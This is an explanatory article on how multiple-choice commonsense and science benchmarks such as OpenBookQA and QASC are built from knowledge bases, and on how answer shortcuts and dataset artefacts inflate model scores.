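# Commonsense and science question-answering benchmarks built from knowledge bases: what they measure and how answer shortcuts inflate their scores

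## How a knowledge base becomes a multiple-choice test, and what a shortcut is

Researchers use question-answering benchmarks to compare language models, the AI systems that read and write text. Many of the benchmarks for common sense and school science were made by turning entries from a knowledge base into multiple-choice items. A knowledge base is a store of facts or rules in a regular form, such as "metal is a thermal conductor". Each item has a stem (the question without its answers) and a handful of choices. One choice is right, and the others are called distractors. People wrote the questions in OpenBookQA, QASC, CommonsenseQA and Social IQa, while programs generated most or all of the text in WordNetQA, DictionaryQA, CycIC and RICA.

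A model's score is the share of items it gets right. The score doesn't reliably measure the share of the underlying facts the model knows if the way the test was built lets the model find the right choice without knowing the fact.

Researchers build tests from knowledge bases, rather than using school exams or questions from crowd workers (people paid small amounts for short online tasks), mainly because it gives them more control. In *What Does My QA Model Know?*, Richardson and Sabharwal (2019) complain that large-scale crowdsourcing gives researchers little say over what knowledge a question requires, while real exam questions tend to mix several difficulties. Starting from a list of definitions lets a researcher test definitions alone. A program can also turn thousands of entries into questions without anyone being paid to write them, though this introduces some noise. Each question comes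 with a record of the fact it was built from, so when a model fails, a researcher can look up the fact it presumably lacked.

### The knowledge stores

Jansen, Wainwright and colleagues (2018) built *WorldTree*, a knowledge base of elementary science, from US exam questions for third to fifth grade. For 1,680 questions, they wrote out the facts that justify the right answer, down to things a five-year-old knows. The average question needed about six facts. They stored the facts as 4,950 rows in 62 tables, one for each kind of relation, such as what is a kind of what, what causes what, and what changes into what. Some columns hold only filler words, so that each row reads as a sentence. *Red Dragon AI at TextGraphs 2019 Shared Task* (2019) shows a row with three cells: "Grass snakes", "live in" and "grass". A second version has about 9,000 facts in 82 tables, according to *On the Challenges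 of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference* (2021).

ConceptNet is a graph of words and short phrases with labelled links between them. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) represents each link as a triple, such as (dog, HasA, tail), and uses a core set of 36 relations that includes UsedFor, AtLocation and Causes. The graph has over 21 million links, most of them from the online dictionary Wiktionary. The everyday knowledge comes largely from Open Mind Common Sense, a project in which volunteers typed in statements of common knowledge, and from online games that collect such statements.

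*ATOMIC* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2018) covers what people do and feel. Crowd workers read 24,000 short events, such as "PersonX pays PersonY a compliment", and answered questions covering nine types of inference, including what X probably wanted, how Y would feel and what X would do next. This produced 877,000 answers. Other workers checked a sample and judged 86.2% of its answers valid, so a question-writer who picked entries at random would start from a doubtful inference about one time in seven.

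WordNet is older and more like a dictionary. *WordNet* (Miller, 1995) describes sets of synonyms with links for "is a kind of", for parts and for opposites. For example, a sugar maple is a maple, a maple is a tree, and a tree is a plant. Each step from one fact to the next is a hop, and a test-maker can make a question harder by asking about things two or three hops apart.

Cyc is the most ambitious of the five. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) says that it began in 1984 and is still going. It is a rule base, a collection of general if-then rules that a program can apply. Its staff wrote tens of millions of these rules by hand in formal logic, and nearly all are true only by default. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), by Cyc's founder Douglas Lenat and Gary Marcus, gives the example of asking whether a person who sees their daughter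 take her first step is smiling. The program chains several rules: daughters are children, people love their children, a first step is an achievement, the achievements of those we love make us happy, and happy people smile. The conclusion is a strong argument but not a certainty, because each rule has exceptions. Cyc is also proprietary, and *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) notes that outsiders can hardly tell how much it covers.

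### Building one item

An invented entry in ConceptNet's style might be (thermometer, UsedFor, measuring temperature). A program has a template, a sentence pattern with slots, for each relation. For UsedFor, the template might be "What is a [thing] used for?" The program puts "thermometer" in the slot, and the last part of the entry, "measuring temperature", becomes the right answer.

The distractors are harder to generate. If the program draws them at random, it may offer "frying eggs" and "winning an election", which people can rule out without knowing much about thermometers. So test-makers usually choose distractors close to the right answer in the same knowledge base. Richardson and Sabharwal do this with WordNet, picking, for example, other members of the same family of concepts. For the thermometer, a program could collect the uses of other instruments, such as measuring air pressure,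 telling the time, or weighing flour. But a close distractor may also be true, and one like "checking for a fever" would spoil the item.

Next comes a filter. Usually several people answer each item, and the makers throw out those that people get wrong. Some makers add adversarial selection, which means that they keep the items or distractors that existing models get wrong. Finally a program shuffles the choices and divides the items into a training set, from which models may learn, and a test set. The result:

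What is a thermometer used for? (A) telling the time (B) measuring air pressure (C) measuring temperature (D) weighing flour

The other way to build the item is to show the fact to a crowd worker and ask for a question. The worker might write, "A nurse thinks a child has a fever. What should she fetch to make sure?", with the choices "a thermometer", "a stethoscope", "a ruler" and "a stopwatch". This question is better in most respects, because it sounds like something a person would ask and never mentions temperature. But answering it also requires knowing that a fever is a raised body temperature, which the starting entry does not contain. The entry is therefore no longer a complete record of the knowledge the item requires, and the benchmark's designers have less control over what that knowledge is.

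Both kinds of benchmark start from a knowledge base. Building either kind can leave an artefact in the dataset, a regularity unrelated to the skill being tested. A shortcut is a rule for picking the answer that works on the dataset because of an artefact. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) add that one can recognise a shortcut in practice because it does well on the standard benchmark but fails when conditions change.

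### What people leave behind, and what programs leave behind

Research on artefacts in language datasets grew quickly in 2017 and 2018, with work on two tasks. In the story cloze task, a model picks which of two endings makes sense for a four-sentence story. In *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017) reported 72.4% accuracy with a simple classifier that was not given the story, compared with 50% for guessing. A year later, two groups reported similar success in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it or does neither.

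*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) traced the problem to the habits of crowd workers. In SNLI, a large inference dataset, each worker saw a photo caption and wrote one sentence that had to be true, one that might be true and one that could not be. Workers found quick ways to do this, such as making the caption vaguer for a true sentence, so that a dog became an animal, and adding "no" or "nobody" for a false one. The instructions also influenced them. The sample answer contained the words "animals" and "outdoors", and both became signs of a true sentence. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) found that three of the ten words that most strongly indicated a contradiction were about sleep. Most captions describe people doing something, and the easiest way to contradict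 that is to say they are asleep.

Programs have no such habits, but they make mistakes that people would not. Poliak and colleagues studied a dataset in which a program had made false sentences by swapping a single word, and some of the results were ungrammatical, such as "That is the way the system creations". The bad grammar seems to have given away the answer. When they checked samples of 50 sentences by hand, 88% of those their model had correctly marked as following from the premise were grammatical, compared with only 20% of those it had correctly marked as not following.

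Poliak and colleagues compared ten datasets and found that neither method of construction was consistently cleaner, though the largest gains over the baseline came where people had written the sentences specifically for the dataset. The two methods differ more reliably in the kind of artefact they produce. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports artefacts in inference data written by language models too. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, which suggests that the models' sentences share patterns.

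### Kinds of shortcut

The invented examples below show the shortcuts that matter for these tests. The last column lists what a model must see to use each shortcut, which determines whether a given check can detect it.

| Shortcut | Example | What the model must see |
|---|---|---|
| Position or length | The right answer is usually the longest: "measuring how hot or cold something is" beside "cutting", "sewing" and "painting" | Choices |
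| Telltale words | Distractors contain "never" more often than right answers do | Choices |
| Odd one out | "Measuring temperature" beside "cutting bread", "cutting paper" and "cutting cloth" | Choices |
| Word overlap | "Which tool shows how hot bath water is?", where only "a water thermometer" repeats a word from the stem | Stem and choices |
| Wrong grammatical type | "A thermometer measures ...", with "temperature", "quickly", "blue" and "to boil" | Stem and choices |
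| Options never mentioned in the stem | "Ana is taller than Ben. Who is taller?", with "Ana", "Ben", "Carl" and "Dora" | Stem and choices |
| Answer follows from the template | Every stem that begins "Is it impossible that" has the answer "yes" | Stem and choices |
| Repeated questions | "What is a thermometer used for?" in the training set, "What do people use a thermometer for?" in the test set | Training set |

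Shortcuts in real data are seldom so obvious. In the story task, the right endings averaged 8.75 words and the wrong ones 8.47, a difference no reader would notice. Gururangan and colleagues found that even the words in SNLI that best predict the label were not very frequent, so a model has to combine many weak clues. Few sentences used only words from their premise, but those that follow from it did so more often (8.8%) than the others (0.2%).

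The thermometer item has a flaw of its own. Two of its four choices begin with "measuring", because the program chose one distractor for its similarity to the right answer, to make the item harder. This similarity creates the reverse of the odd-one-out shortcut. A test-taker who knows nothing about thermometers can guess between the two similar choices, which raises the chance of a correct answer from one in four to one in two.

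The usual safeguards have limited effect. Shuffling the answer options addresses only the position shortcut in the table. Removing items that people get wrong does not help much either, because people who know what a thermometer is for will get the item right whether or not it has an artefact.

### Partial-input baselines

The standard check is a partial-input baseline, a model that is trained and tested on only part of each item to see whether it needs the rest. For inference datasets, this means hiding the premise. For multiple-choice tests, it usually means hiding the stem and measuring choices-only accuracy, the share of items the model gets right from the answer choices alone. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) calls these checks "dataset ablations", and *HypoNLI* (2020) lists "annotation artifacts", "statistical irregularities" and "partial-input heuristics"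 as names for what they reveal.

Richardson and Sabharwal ran several checks of this kind on their own items. Two models were given only the answer choices, without the stem. One scored each choice by itself, which can pick up telltale words, and the other compared the choices and picked the one least like the rest. Another baseline measured only how similar the stem's words were to the words of each choice, which detects overlap that a choices-only model cannot.

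Choices-only accuracy should be compared with chance, the accuracy of random guessing, which is one divided by the number of choices: 25% for four choices, 20% for five and 12.5% for eight. A choices-only accuracy of 40% on a four-choice test is 15 percentage points above chance. Small gaps on small tests are weak evidence of a shortcut because random guessing can produce them. On a test of 500 four-choice items, random guessing scores between about 21% and 29% in 95% of attempts.

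Random guessing is the right comparison only if the correct answers are spread evenly. Otherwise, a model should be compared with the majority baseline, which always gives the most common answer. Poliak and colleagues tested a model that saw the hypothesis but not the premise. On one dataset it scored 85.27%, the same as the majority baseline, so that score doesn't show that the hypotheses contained clues to the labels. On SNLI it scored 69%, against 34.28% for the majority baseline, so there the hypotheses did contain such clues.

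A score above chance does not show what information the model used. On another of the ten datasets, the model without the premise got 86.57%, against a majority baseline of 65.44%, and beat the best published system that had seen both sentences. Many of the dataset's hypotheses were sentences such as "Experts were sentient" or "The campaign was sentient", which anyone who knows what the words mean can judge without a premise. Poliak and colleagues distinguish this from a statistical quirk because it is knowledge about the world, even if it is not the inference that the dataset was supposed to test. It is similarly unclear whether choices-only results come from knowledge or from statistical quirks, and this has become a separate dispute with today's much more knowledgeable models.

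A baseline that scores at chance does not prove that a dataset is free of artefacts. The story task's creators tried nine baselines, which all scored near chance, but Schwartz and colleagues later found a large artefact using features of writing style. A model can also miss an artefact because it is too weak to learn the task. Poliak and colleagues' partial-input model scored 49.95% on a two-label dataset about what pronouns refer to. The best system with the full input had scored 49.5%, so the comparison could not show whether the dataset had an artefact.

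### Artefacts in the data and rules in the model

A partial-input baseline can show that a dataset contains clues to the answer, but not whether another model, given the whole item, uses them. Geirhos and colleagues distinguish the shortcut opportunity, which lies in the data, from the decision rule, which lies in the model. They illustrate this with a small neural network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network could have learned to use shape, size or position, and an ordinary test set with the same arrangement would not have revealed which. When the researchers moved the shapes to other corners, accuracy fell to the level of guessing because the network had learned position.

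Artefacts are also a property of the whole dataset, not of any single item. A sentence that begins with "Nobody" can validly contradict its caption, but in the SNLI data that Poliak and colleagues examined, "Nobody" occurred 52 times, every time in a contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting such items can backfire, because removing every contradiction that contains "no" makes "no" a sign that the sentence is not a contradiction. The clues remain as long as the dataset is unchanged, and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) again lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top signs of contradiction in SNLI.

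To find out whether full models relied on such clues, Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into "easy" items, which their classifier got right without the premise, and "hard" items, which it got wrong. The best of three strong models of the time scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that the models relied heavily on artefacts. The gap fits that conclusion but does not establish it, because items without an obvious clue may be harder for other reasons, and 72.7% is still about twice what guessing would give.

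Better evidence comes from changing the clue while keeping the required knowledge the same, as with the stars and moons. If right answers tend to be the longest, researchers can lengthen the distractors and test the model again. A fall in accuracy would mean that the model had relied partly on length. How the model was trained also matters. Fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on examples of the task, gives it thousands of chances to learn the quirks of one dataset. A model in a zero-shot test, with no training on examples of the task, has not had those chances unless the questions were already in its training text.

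## OpenBookQA: questions written from a book of science facts

OpenBookQA is an elementary science test published in 2018 by researchers at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle and Heidelberg University. Crowd workers wrote its 5,957 four-choice questions from 1,326 facts in the WorldTree knowledge base. The name comes from open-book exams, which let students consult a textbook and so test whether they can apply a fact more than whether they remember it. In *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?*, Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues (2018) supply the facts as the "book" and expect the test-taker to bring the everyday knowledge.

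One question asks which of four things would let the most heat through. The choices are "a steel spoon in a cafeteria", "a new pair of jeans", "a calvin klein cotton hat" and "a cotton candy at a store". The core fact from the book is that metal is a thermal conductor. To choose the spoon, a test-taker also has to know that steel is a metal and that heat travels through thermal conductors. The question doesn't contain the words "metal", "thermal" or "conductor", so even finding the right fact in the book takes some understanding.

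### From fact to question

WorldTree's makers had marked 2,287 facts as central to at least one explanation. Mihaylov and colleagues kept the 1,326 that seemed general enough to apply in many situations. They hired experienced crowd workers in North America through the website Amazon Mechanical Turk and put every question through nine steps:

1. A worker sees a random fact from the book.
2. The worker thinks of a second, commonly known fact that combines with the core fact to give a new statement.
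3. The worker turns that statement into a question with one right answer and three distractors.
4. A program checks the form. It requires four choices, either all of three words or fewer or all of four words or more, and rejects negative words such as "not" and "except".
5. The worker tries the question on two existing question-answering programs and rewrites it until both fail. The top three sentences that one of them retrieves must also be too little to answer the question.
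6. Five other workers answer the question.
7. The researchers keep it if at least four of the five get it right.
8. A program shuffles the choices.
9. The question enters the dataset, along with its core fact and the worker's second fact.

Step 7 removed 2,183 of 8,140 questions, or 27%. An expert at the institute also screened the 500 questions in the test set and the 500 in the development set, which researchers use to tune a model before testing it. The remaining 4,957 questions form the training set.

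Before step 8 shuffled the answers, the right answer was in position A in 69% of questions, presumably because people write down the right answer first and then think of wrong ones. Without the shuffle, a program that always chose A would have beaten every model in the 2018 paper except one that was given both facts behind each question.

The check on length in step 4 was looser. In the finished dataset, the right answer is the longest choice in 18.6% of questions and the shortest in 3.6%. Both figures are below the 25% expected by chance, apparently because the counts leave out questions where choices tie for longest or shortest. Such ties are common because the average choice is under three words long. In the spoon question, for example, the spoon and cotton candy choices have six words each and the jeans and hat choices have five, so no single choice is the longest or the shortest.

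A right answer is therefore the sole longest choice about five times as often as it is the sole shortest. Even this ratio may exaggerate the bias, because one-word choices easily tie for shortest, so a sole shortest choice is probably rarer than a sole longest one, whichever choice is right. It would be better to compare how often the right answer is the longest with how often each distractor is, but the published statistics do not include the figures for distractors.

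### What the two solvers could not catch

Step 5 is a form of adversarial selection. One of its two programs, the retrieval solver, searches a large body of text for sentences that match the stem and a choice. The other picks the choice whose words are most strongly associated with those in the stem. The retrieval solver scores 0% on the finished dataset by design.

Mihaylov and colleagues then tested other systems. Some were existing solvers that had done well on school science exams but had not been trained on OpenBookQA. Others were small neural networks that had been trained on it but had no store of facts to consult.

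| System | What it received | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | Nothing | 25.0% |
| TupleInference (existing solver) | Stem, choices, outside text | 17.9% |
| PMI (existing solver) | Stem, choices, outside text | 21.2% |
| TableILP (existing solver) | Stem, choices, tables of facts | 23.4% |
| DGEM (existing solver) | Stem, choices, outside text | 24.4% |
| Plausible answer detector (trained) | Choices only | 49.6% |
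| Odd-one-out solver (trained) | Choices only | 50.2% |
| Question match (trained) | Stem and choices | 50.2% |
| Knowledge reader (trained) | Stem, choices, core fact | 55.8% |
| Knowledge reader (trained) | Stem, choices, both facts | 76.9% |
| People | Stem and choices | 91.7% |

The existing solvers' low scores are weaker evidence of the questions' difficulty than they seem. These solvers draw on much the same text as the retrieval solver, and some match words in much the same way. The workers had rewritten any question whose right answer such a search would support, so TupleInference, which relies on word overlap, predictably fell well below chance. When the researchers also gave it the 1,326 book facts, its score rose to 26.6%.

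The plausible answer detector, which scores each choice separately, and the odd-one-out solver, which compares all four, both reached about twice the chance level from the choices alone. Richardson and Sabharwal later used the same two kinds of partial-input baseline. The question match model was also given the question stems but scored no better, so it probably relied on much the same clues.

All the trained models without facts correctly answered a question about what magma contains. The right answer is "particles of iron", and the distractors are leaves, soda and Silly Putty. The two programs in step 5 could not stop a question like this because they measure how well each choice fits the stem, without comparing the choices with one another. A worker could write one sensible choice and three silly ones, and the question would still pass as long as the sensible choice had little obvious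 connection to the words of the stem. The filter also checked one question at a time, so it could not detect that silly choices are nearly always wrong, a pattern that a model can learn from the 4,957 training questions.

The ban on negative words probably made this worse. It removed an easy way to fool the solvers, but it also meant that almost no question asks for the false choice. Mihaylov and colleagues point out that a choice like "flying cats" is therefore very unlikely to be right. A few questions still ask for the false choice, including one that begins "Layers of the earth include all but", which contains none of the banned words.

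Having to defeat the solvers may also have led workers to word correct answers oddly, which they had no need to do for distractors. Another question that all the trained models got right asks what might lower a body's temperature, and its answer is "fluid spreads from pores". Nobody would normally describe sweating that way, but a worker trying to avoid familiar word pairs might. Mihaylov and colleagues attribute the models' success on this question to the closeness in meaning of "pores" and "body", but that cannot be the whole explanation, because two of the four models were never given the word "body".

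The clues also seem to be concentrated in certain questions. The four best trained models that were given no facts (the three in the table and ESIM) were all right on the same 34.4% of the development questions and all wrong on another 23.6%. If their successes had been independent, these figures would have been about 9% and 4%. Some of the same researchers later built QASC and chose its distractors to fool trained models as well.

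### What the questions require

Mihaylov and colleagues checked 100 training questions by hand and found 21 that did not need the core fact the worker had started from. For example, a worker given "clouds produce rain" wrote a question about what clouds are like on a rainy day, with the choices low, white, small and gray. Anyone who has looked up in bad weather can answer it, and knowing that clouds produce rain doesn't help. With a sample of 100, the true share could plausibly be between 14% and 30%. It may differ in the test set, which had the extra screening.

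The other 79 questions needed an average of 1.16 further facts, most of them simple. In 29% of the questions, the missing fact was a property of an object, such as a belt buckle being made of metal. In 20%, it was the category something belongs to, such as granite being a rock. The rest needed definitions, causes, general science or miscellaneous knowledge, such as that Japan often has earthquakes. These questions have the intended two-fact structure, and the hard part is picking the right facts and combining them.

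To see which of those two was harder, the researchers ran an oracle experiment, in which they gave a model the facts that a working system would have to find for itself. With the core fact alone, the model reached 55.8% accuracy, between five and six points above the best model without facts. Adding related entries from WordNet raised accuracy to 56.3%, while adding entries from ConceptNet lowered it to 53.7%. With both the core fact and the worker's second fact, the model reached 76.9%.

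Mihaylov and colleagues took this jump as a sign that better retrieval would help, and it probably would. But some of the 21-point gain may come from a new shortcut that the experiment itself introduced. The person who wrote the question also supplied the second fact, which can reveal the answer. One development question asks what frilled sharks and angler fish are called because they live so far down. The right answer is "Deep sea animals", and the second fact lists both fish as examples of deep sea animals, so a model can get this right by matching words. Two of the three questions the paper prints to show where the facts helped have this kind of overlap.

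The experiment may also understate the value of the right knowledge, because many of the workers' second facts were incomplete, included too much or were only distantly related to the question. The researchers warn against treating them as the correct missing facts. On 42 of the 500 development questions, the model given both facts was wrong, and so were all four models given no facts. One of these questions was based on the fact that measuring is an example of collecting data. It was about gathering evidence for a court case, and the right answer was to speak with a witness. Although the second fact was that interviews are used to collect data, the model put more than 99% of its confidence in deleting the case files.

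The questions that best match the dataset's purpose are the 69 in the development set (14%) that no model could answer without facts but the model given both facts got right. This is a low estimate of how many questions test the combining of facts, since a question can require knowledge in principle and still contain a clue that lets a model answer without it.

### How well people do

Mihaylov and colleagues first estimated human accuracy, usually given as 92%, from the answers collected in step 6, without giving anyone the finished test. They had already used those answers to decide which questions to keep. Every question they kept had at least four right answers out of five, so the average could not have been below 80%, however hard the questions were.

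The filter can raise the recorded accuracy substantially. If people had an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, about 74% of the questions would pass the filter, and the recorded accuracy on those would be 89%, because the filter keeps the questions on which the five workers happened to do well. Mihaylov and colleagues saw this danger and subtracted three points from the recorded figures, which left 91.7% for the test set and 89.3% for the development set. Their statistical argument for three points accounts for random error in 2,500 independent answers, but not for the selection of questions.

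A second check is more convincing because it used answers that had played no role in the filtering. The researchers collected five new answers to each of 100 random questions from every part of the dataset. Accuracy was 88.6% on the training questions, 90.2% on the development questions and 91.6% on the test questions, so the 92% estimate seems about right for the test set. That estimate describes the average worker on questions that most workers can answer, and a careful person with time to think might well do better.

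### Scores since 2018

Models soon closed most of the gap. *Careful Selection of Knowledge to solve Open Book Question Answering* (Banerjee, Pal and colleagues, 2019) reported 72.0% accuracy, 11.6 points above the previous best. Its system combined the language models of the time with a search for useful facts, and re-ranked the results so that each fact added new information.

Later scores are harder to compare because some models have trained on the dataset. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) notes that the training data of FLAN-T5, a Google language model, explicitly included OpenBookQA. FLAN-T5's results on OpenBookQA are therefore not zero-shot, even when the prompt contains no examples.

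By January 2025, Mistral-Large had scored 89.4% on the test questions with five worked examples in its prompt. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) quotes this figure from HELM, a public collection of model evaluations. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Cohere, which averaged about 87% on OpenBookQA. That average understates what the best models can do, because the ten included small, cheap models, two of which scored only 53% and 56% across the study's twelve benchmarks. Scores this close to the human estimate leave little room to tell which strong model knows more science.

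Several recent studies have tested language models on the answer choices alone, but most report OpenBookQA only as part of a larger pool. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (Balepur and Rudinger, 2024) combines OpenBookQA's 500 test questions with those of five other datasets. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) tests 27 models, including OpenAI's o3, on a suite of benchmarks that includes OpenBookQA.

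*BenchMarker* does give a separate figure. It showed the choices without the stem to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, three leading models of 2025, and their majority vote was right on 51% of the questions. The two choices-only models scored almost exactly the same in 2018, but they had learned from thousands of OpenBookQA questions, while the newer models worked from a general prompt that told them to reason step by step.

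The newer models may also have reached their answers differently. Balepur and colleagues asked each one to guess the missing question, and another model judged whether the guess matched the real one. They counted an item as having a shortcut only if the vote was right and the guessed question was wrong. 21% of items met both conditions. In another 30% of items, the models had in effect worked out the question and answered it.

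Even 21% probably overestimates the share of questions that contain a clue, because it includes lucky guesses. If the models had guessed at random on the 70% of items where they did not both recover the question and answer it correctly, they could have been right on up to 17.5% of all items. The estimate also depends on the model, and the separate figures were 22% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 23% for GPT-5 and 32% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

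When the ten models saw the question stem as well as the choices, they averaged 86% on the items flagged for shortcuts and 87% on the rest, so dropping the flagged items would hardly change the score. Dropping every item that the vote got right from the choices alone would lower the average to about 84%. This three-point drop is also an imperfect measure of inflation, because a question whose choices are easy to interpret may also be an easy question.

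Other flaws in the dataset push scores down. Balepur and colleagues checked the questions against 19 rules that educators use for writing exams, such as stating the problem clearly and having only one best answer. They judged that 90% of the OpenBookQA questions broke at least two rules. The models averaged 86% on those questions and 92% on the others. Their search also found 4% of the questions on web pages, but it missed many copies that human checkers could find.

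## QASC: two-fact questions with wrong answers chosen to fool models

OpenBookQA had two fixable weaknesses. It reliably recorded only one of the facts behind each question, and models could get half the questions right from the choices alone. QASC (Question Answering via Sentence Composition) followed in 2019, largely from the same group at the Allen Institute for AI. It has 9,980 questions on elementary and middle-school science, each with eight choices. *QASC* (Khot, Clark and colleagues, 2020) supplies both facts for every question and uses language models to pick most of the wrong answers.

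### From two facts to one question

The researchers began by hand-picking 928 seed facts that looked easy to combine with others. Of these, 356 came from WorldTree, 123 from an extension of WorldTree to middle-school science, and 449 from the CK-12 Foundation, which publishes free textbooks. The second fact in each question comes from a corpus of 17 million sentences that the researchers filtered from 73 million web documents.

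Each crowd worker saw one seed fact and searched the corpus for a second fact that shared an important word with it. The worker then wrote a composed fact, which follows from the other two but leaves out the word that links them. The last step was to turn the composed fact into a question. The paper's main example goes like this:

- Seed fact: Differential heating of air produces wind.
- Second fact: Wind is used for producing electricity.
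- Composed fact: Differential heating of air can be harnessed for electricity production.
- Question: Differential heating of air can be harnessed for what?

The word "wind" appears in neither the question nor the answer, so the test-taker has to think of it. A program enforced this by rejecting questions and answers that used the linking word. For example, a worker might combine "pesticides cause pollution" with "Air pollution harms animals" and ask what can harm animals. The program would accept the answer "pesticides" but not "pollution", which follows from the second fact alone.

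In symbols, the wind example is:

produces(heating of air, wind) ∧ used for(wind, electricity) ⇒ harnessed for(heating of air, electricity)

The general form is r₁(x, y) ∧ r₂(y, z) ⇒ r₃(x, z). If x is related to y in one way and y is related to z in another, then x is related to z in a third way. The question gives x and r₃, and the test-taker has to work out y, r₁ and r₂ to find z.

Many other two-hop questions state both steps. If a question asks which government post the lead actress of a certain film held, the reader knows to find the actress first and then her post. Khot and colleagues found that 47 of 50 questions from HotpotQA stated both steps. Crowd workers wrote that dataset's questions from pairs of Wikipedia pages.

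The QASC paper also examined 50 of the dataset's questions. Seven needed only one of the two facts, four used neither, and the other 39 needed both. Only two of those 39 stated both relations in the question. The 39 questions involved 25 different composition rules, so a model can't answer many of them by learning one pattern. For example, two of the questions ask only about a cause but combine different relations. In one, transplanted organs can trigger an immune response because of something located on their cells (location, then cause). In the other, carbon dioxide in groundwater creates caverns because it forms an acid that dissolves limestone (cause, then cause).

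Of the 50 questions sampled, 11 (22%) did not need both facts. With so small a sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 35%. Leaving out the linking word evidently did not guarantee that a question required two hops, perhaps because the corpus is so large that a single sentence sometimes states the composed fact.

### Finding the second fact

Leaving out the linking word also makes the facts hard to find. An ordinary search looks for sentences that share words with the stem and a choice. In at least 96% of the questions the workers wrote, one of the two facts shared no more than three significant words with the stem and the right answer. Khot and colleagues therefore search twice:

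1. They search the corpus with the stem and one choice, and keep 20 sentences.
2. For each of these, they search for four more sentences. Each must contain a word that the first sentence introduced, and a word from the stem or choice that the first sentence lacked.
3. They discard pairs of sentences that do not touch on both the stem and the choice.
4. They add up the two search scores for each pair and keep the ten best sentences.

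In the wind example, the first search could find the sentence about heating, which introduces "wind" but does not mention electricity. The second search would then look for sentences containing both "wind" and "electricity". For 44.4% of questions, the two-step method found both facts the worker had used, compared with 2.9% for a single search.

### Why four choices were not enough

The first version of QASC had four choices per question, like OpenBookQA. Workers wrote three distractors for each question, at least one of which had to fool either a search-based solver or BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Workers earned $1.25 per question and another 25 cents if they fooled both programs. They wrote 11,021 questions, and five other people answered each one. The researchers set aside every question that two or more of the five got wrong or called unanswerable.

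On the remaining 7,660 questions, the search-based solver scored 32.3% and BERT 38.7%, against a chance level of 25%. BERT had trained on other science questions but not on these. After fine-tuning on QASC's training questions, it scored 63.3% on the development set. It scored 78.2% when given sentences from a single search and 86.4% with two-step retrieval.

Khot and colleagues concluded that the workers' distractors were too easy to rule out once a model had the right sentences to read. For example, the question about what can trigger an immune response offered "desire", "pain" and "death" as wrong answers alongside the correct one, "transplanted organs". The wrong answers may have fooled a program that looks for associations, but no chain of facts connects them to the question.

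A high score with retrieval does not by itself indicate shortcuts, because a model can earn it by finding the two facts and picking the answer they support, which is the skill QASC is meant to test. The 63.3% score without retrieved sentences is more suspicious. Some of it must come from science that BERT had already learned, and some may come from patterns in how workers wrote distractors. A choices-only test of the four-choice version would have helped separate the two, but Khot and colleagues do not report one.

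### How the new distractors were chosen

The researchers kept the stems and replaced or added to the choices. For each question they did the following:

1. They collected the right answers to other questions in the same part of the dataset (training, development or test). They used only the 300 questions whose source facts had the least in common with this one, so that a borrowed answer was unlikely to be right here too.
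2. They kept answers close in length to the right one, within two words and 50% of its characters.
3. They ran a fine-tuned BERT model on these candidates and kept the 30 or so that it found most convincing.
4. For development and test questions, three people marked every candidate that could be right, and the researchers removed any that even one person had marked. They also dropped questions with too many valid answers, which cost them 20% of these two sets. Training questions skipped this check, so some of their distractors may be correct.
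5. Two further BERT models scored the remaining candidates. The researchers ranked each candidate by how many of the two models preferred it to the right answer.
6. They broke ties by subtracting the right answer's score from the candidate's and adding up the differences for the two models.
7. They added the top candidates to any valid distractors the workers had written, until each question had eight choices.

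Suppose both models give the right answer a score of 0.20. One candidate distractor gets 0.25 and 0.22, so it fools both models. Another gets 0.45 and 0.15, so it fools only one. The first ranks higher, although the second has a larger total margin over the right answer (0.20 against 0.07). The ranking therefore favours distractors that work on both models over those that exploit a quirk of one.

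Borrowing answers also let the researchers restore 2,774 questions they had set aside, often because a worker's distractor was arguably right. Each of these questions got seven new distractors.

The table shows how a fine-tuned BERT model scored on the development questions.

| Version | Single search | Two-step retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Four choices, written by workers | 78.2% | 86.4% |
| Eight choices, random distractors | 74.9% | 83.3% |
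| Eight choices, selected distractors | 61.7% | 72.9% |

Adding random distractors lowered the score mainly by making lucky guesses rarer. If a model can answer some questions and guesses at random on the rest, a score of 86.4% with four choices means it can answer about 82% of the questions, and 83.3% with eight choices means it can answer about 81%. The selected distractors lower that estimate to 69%.

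The last drop in score is partly circular, because the researchers chose the distractors to fool BERT models and then tested a BERT model. The drop shows that the selection worked, but it does not measure how much harder the questions became for other kinds of models. The lower score also does not show that the model used sound reasoning to reach its remaining right answers.

### Do shortcuts remain?

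Every borrowed distractor is the right answer to some other question, so a model should not be able to find the right choice by how much it sounds like an answer. To test this, Khot and colleagues trained the odd-one-out model from the OpenBookQA study, which is given only the answer choices. It scored 18.0% on the QASC test set, where chance is 12.5%, compared with 50.2% on OpenBookQA. They concluded that QASC has no easy shortcuts for such models.

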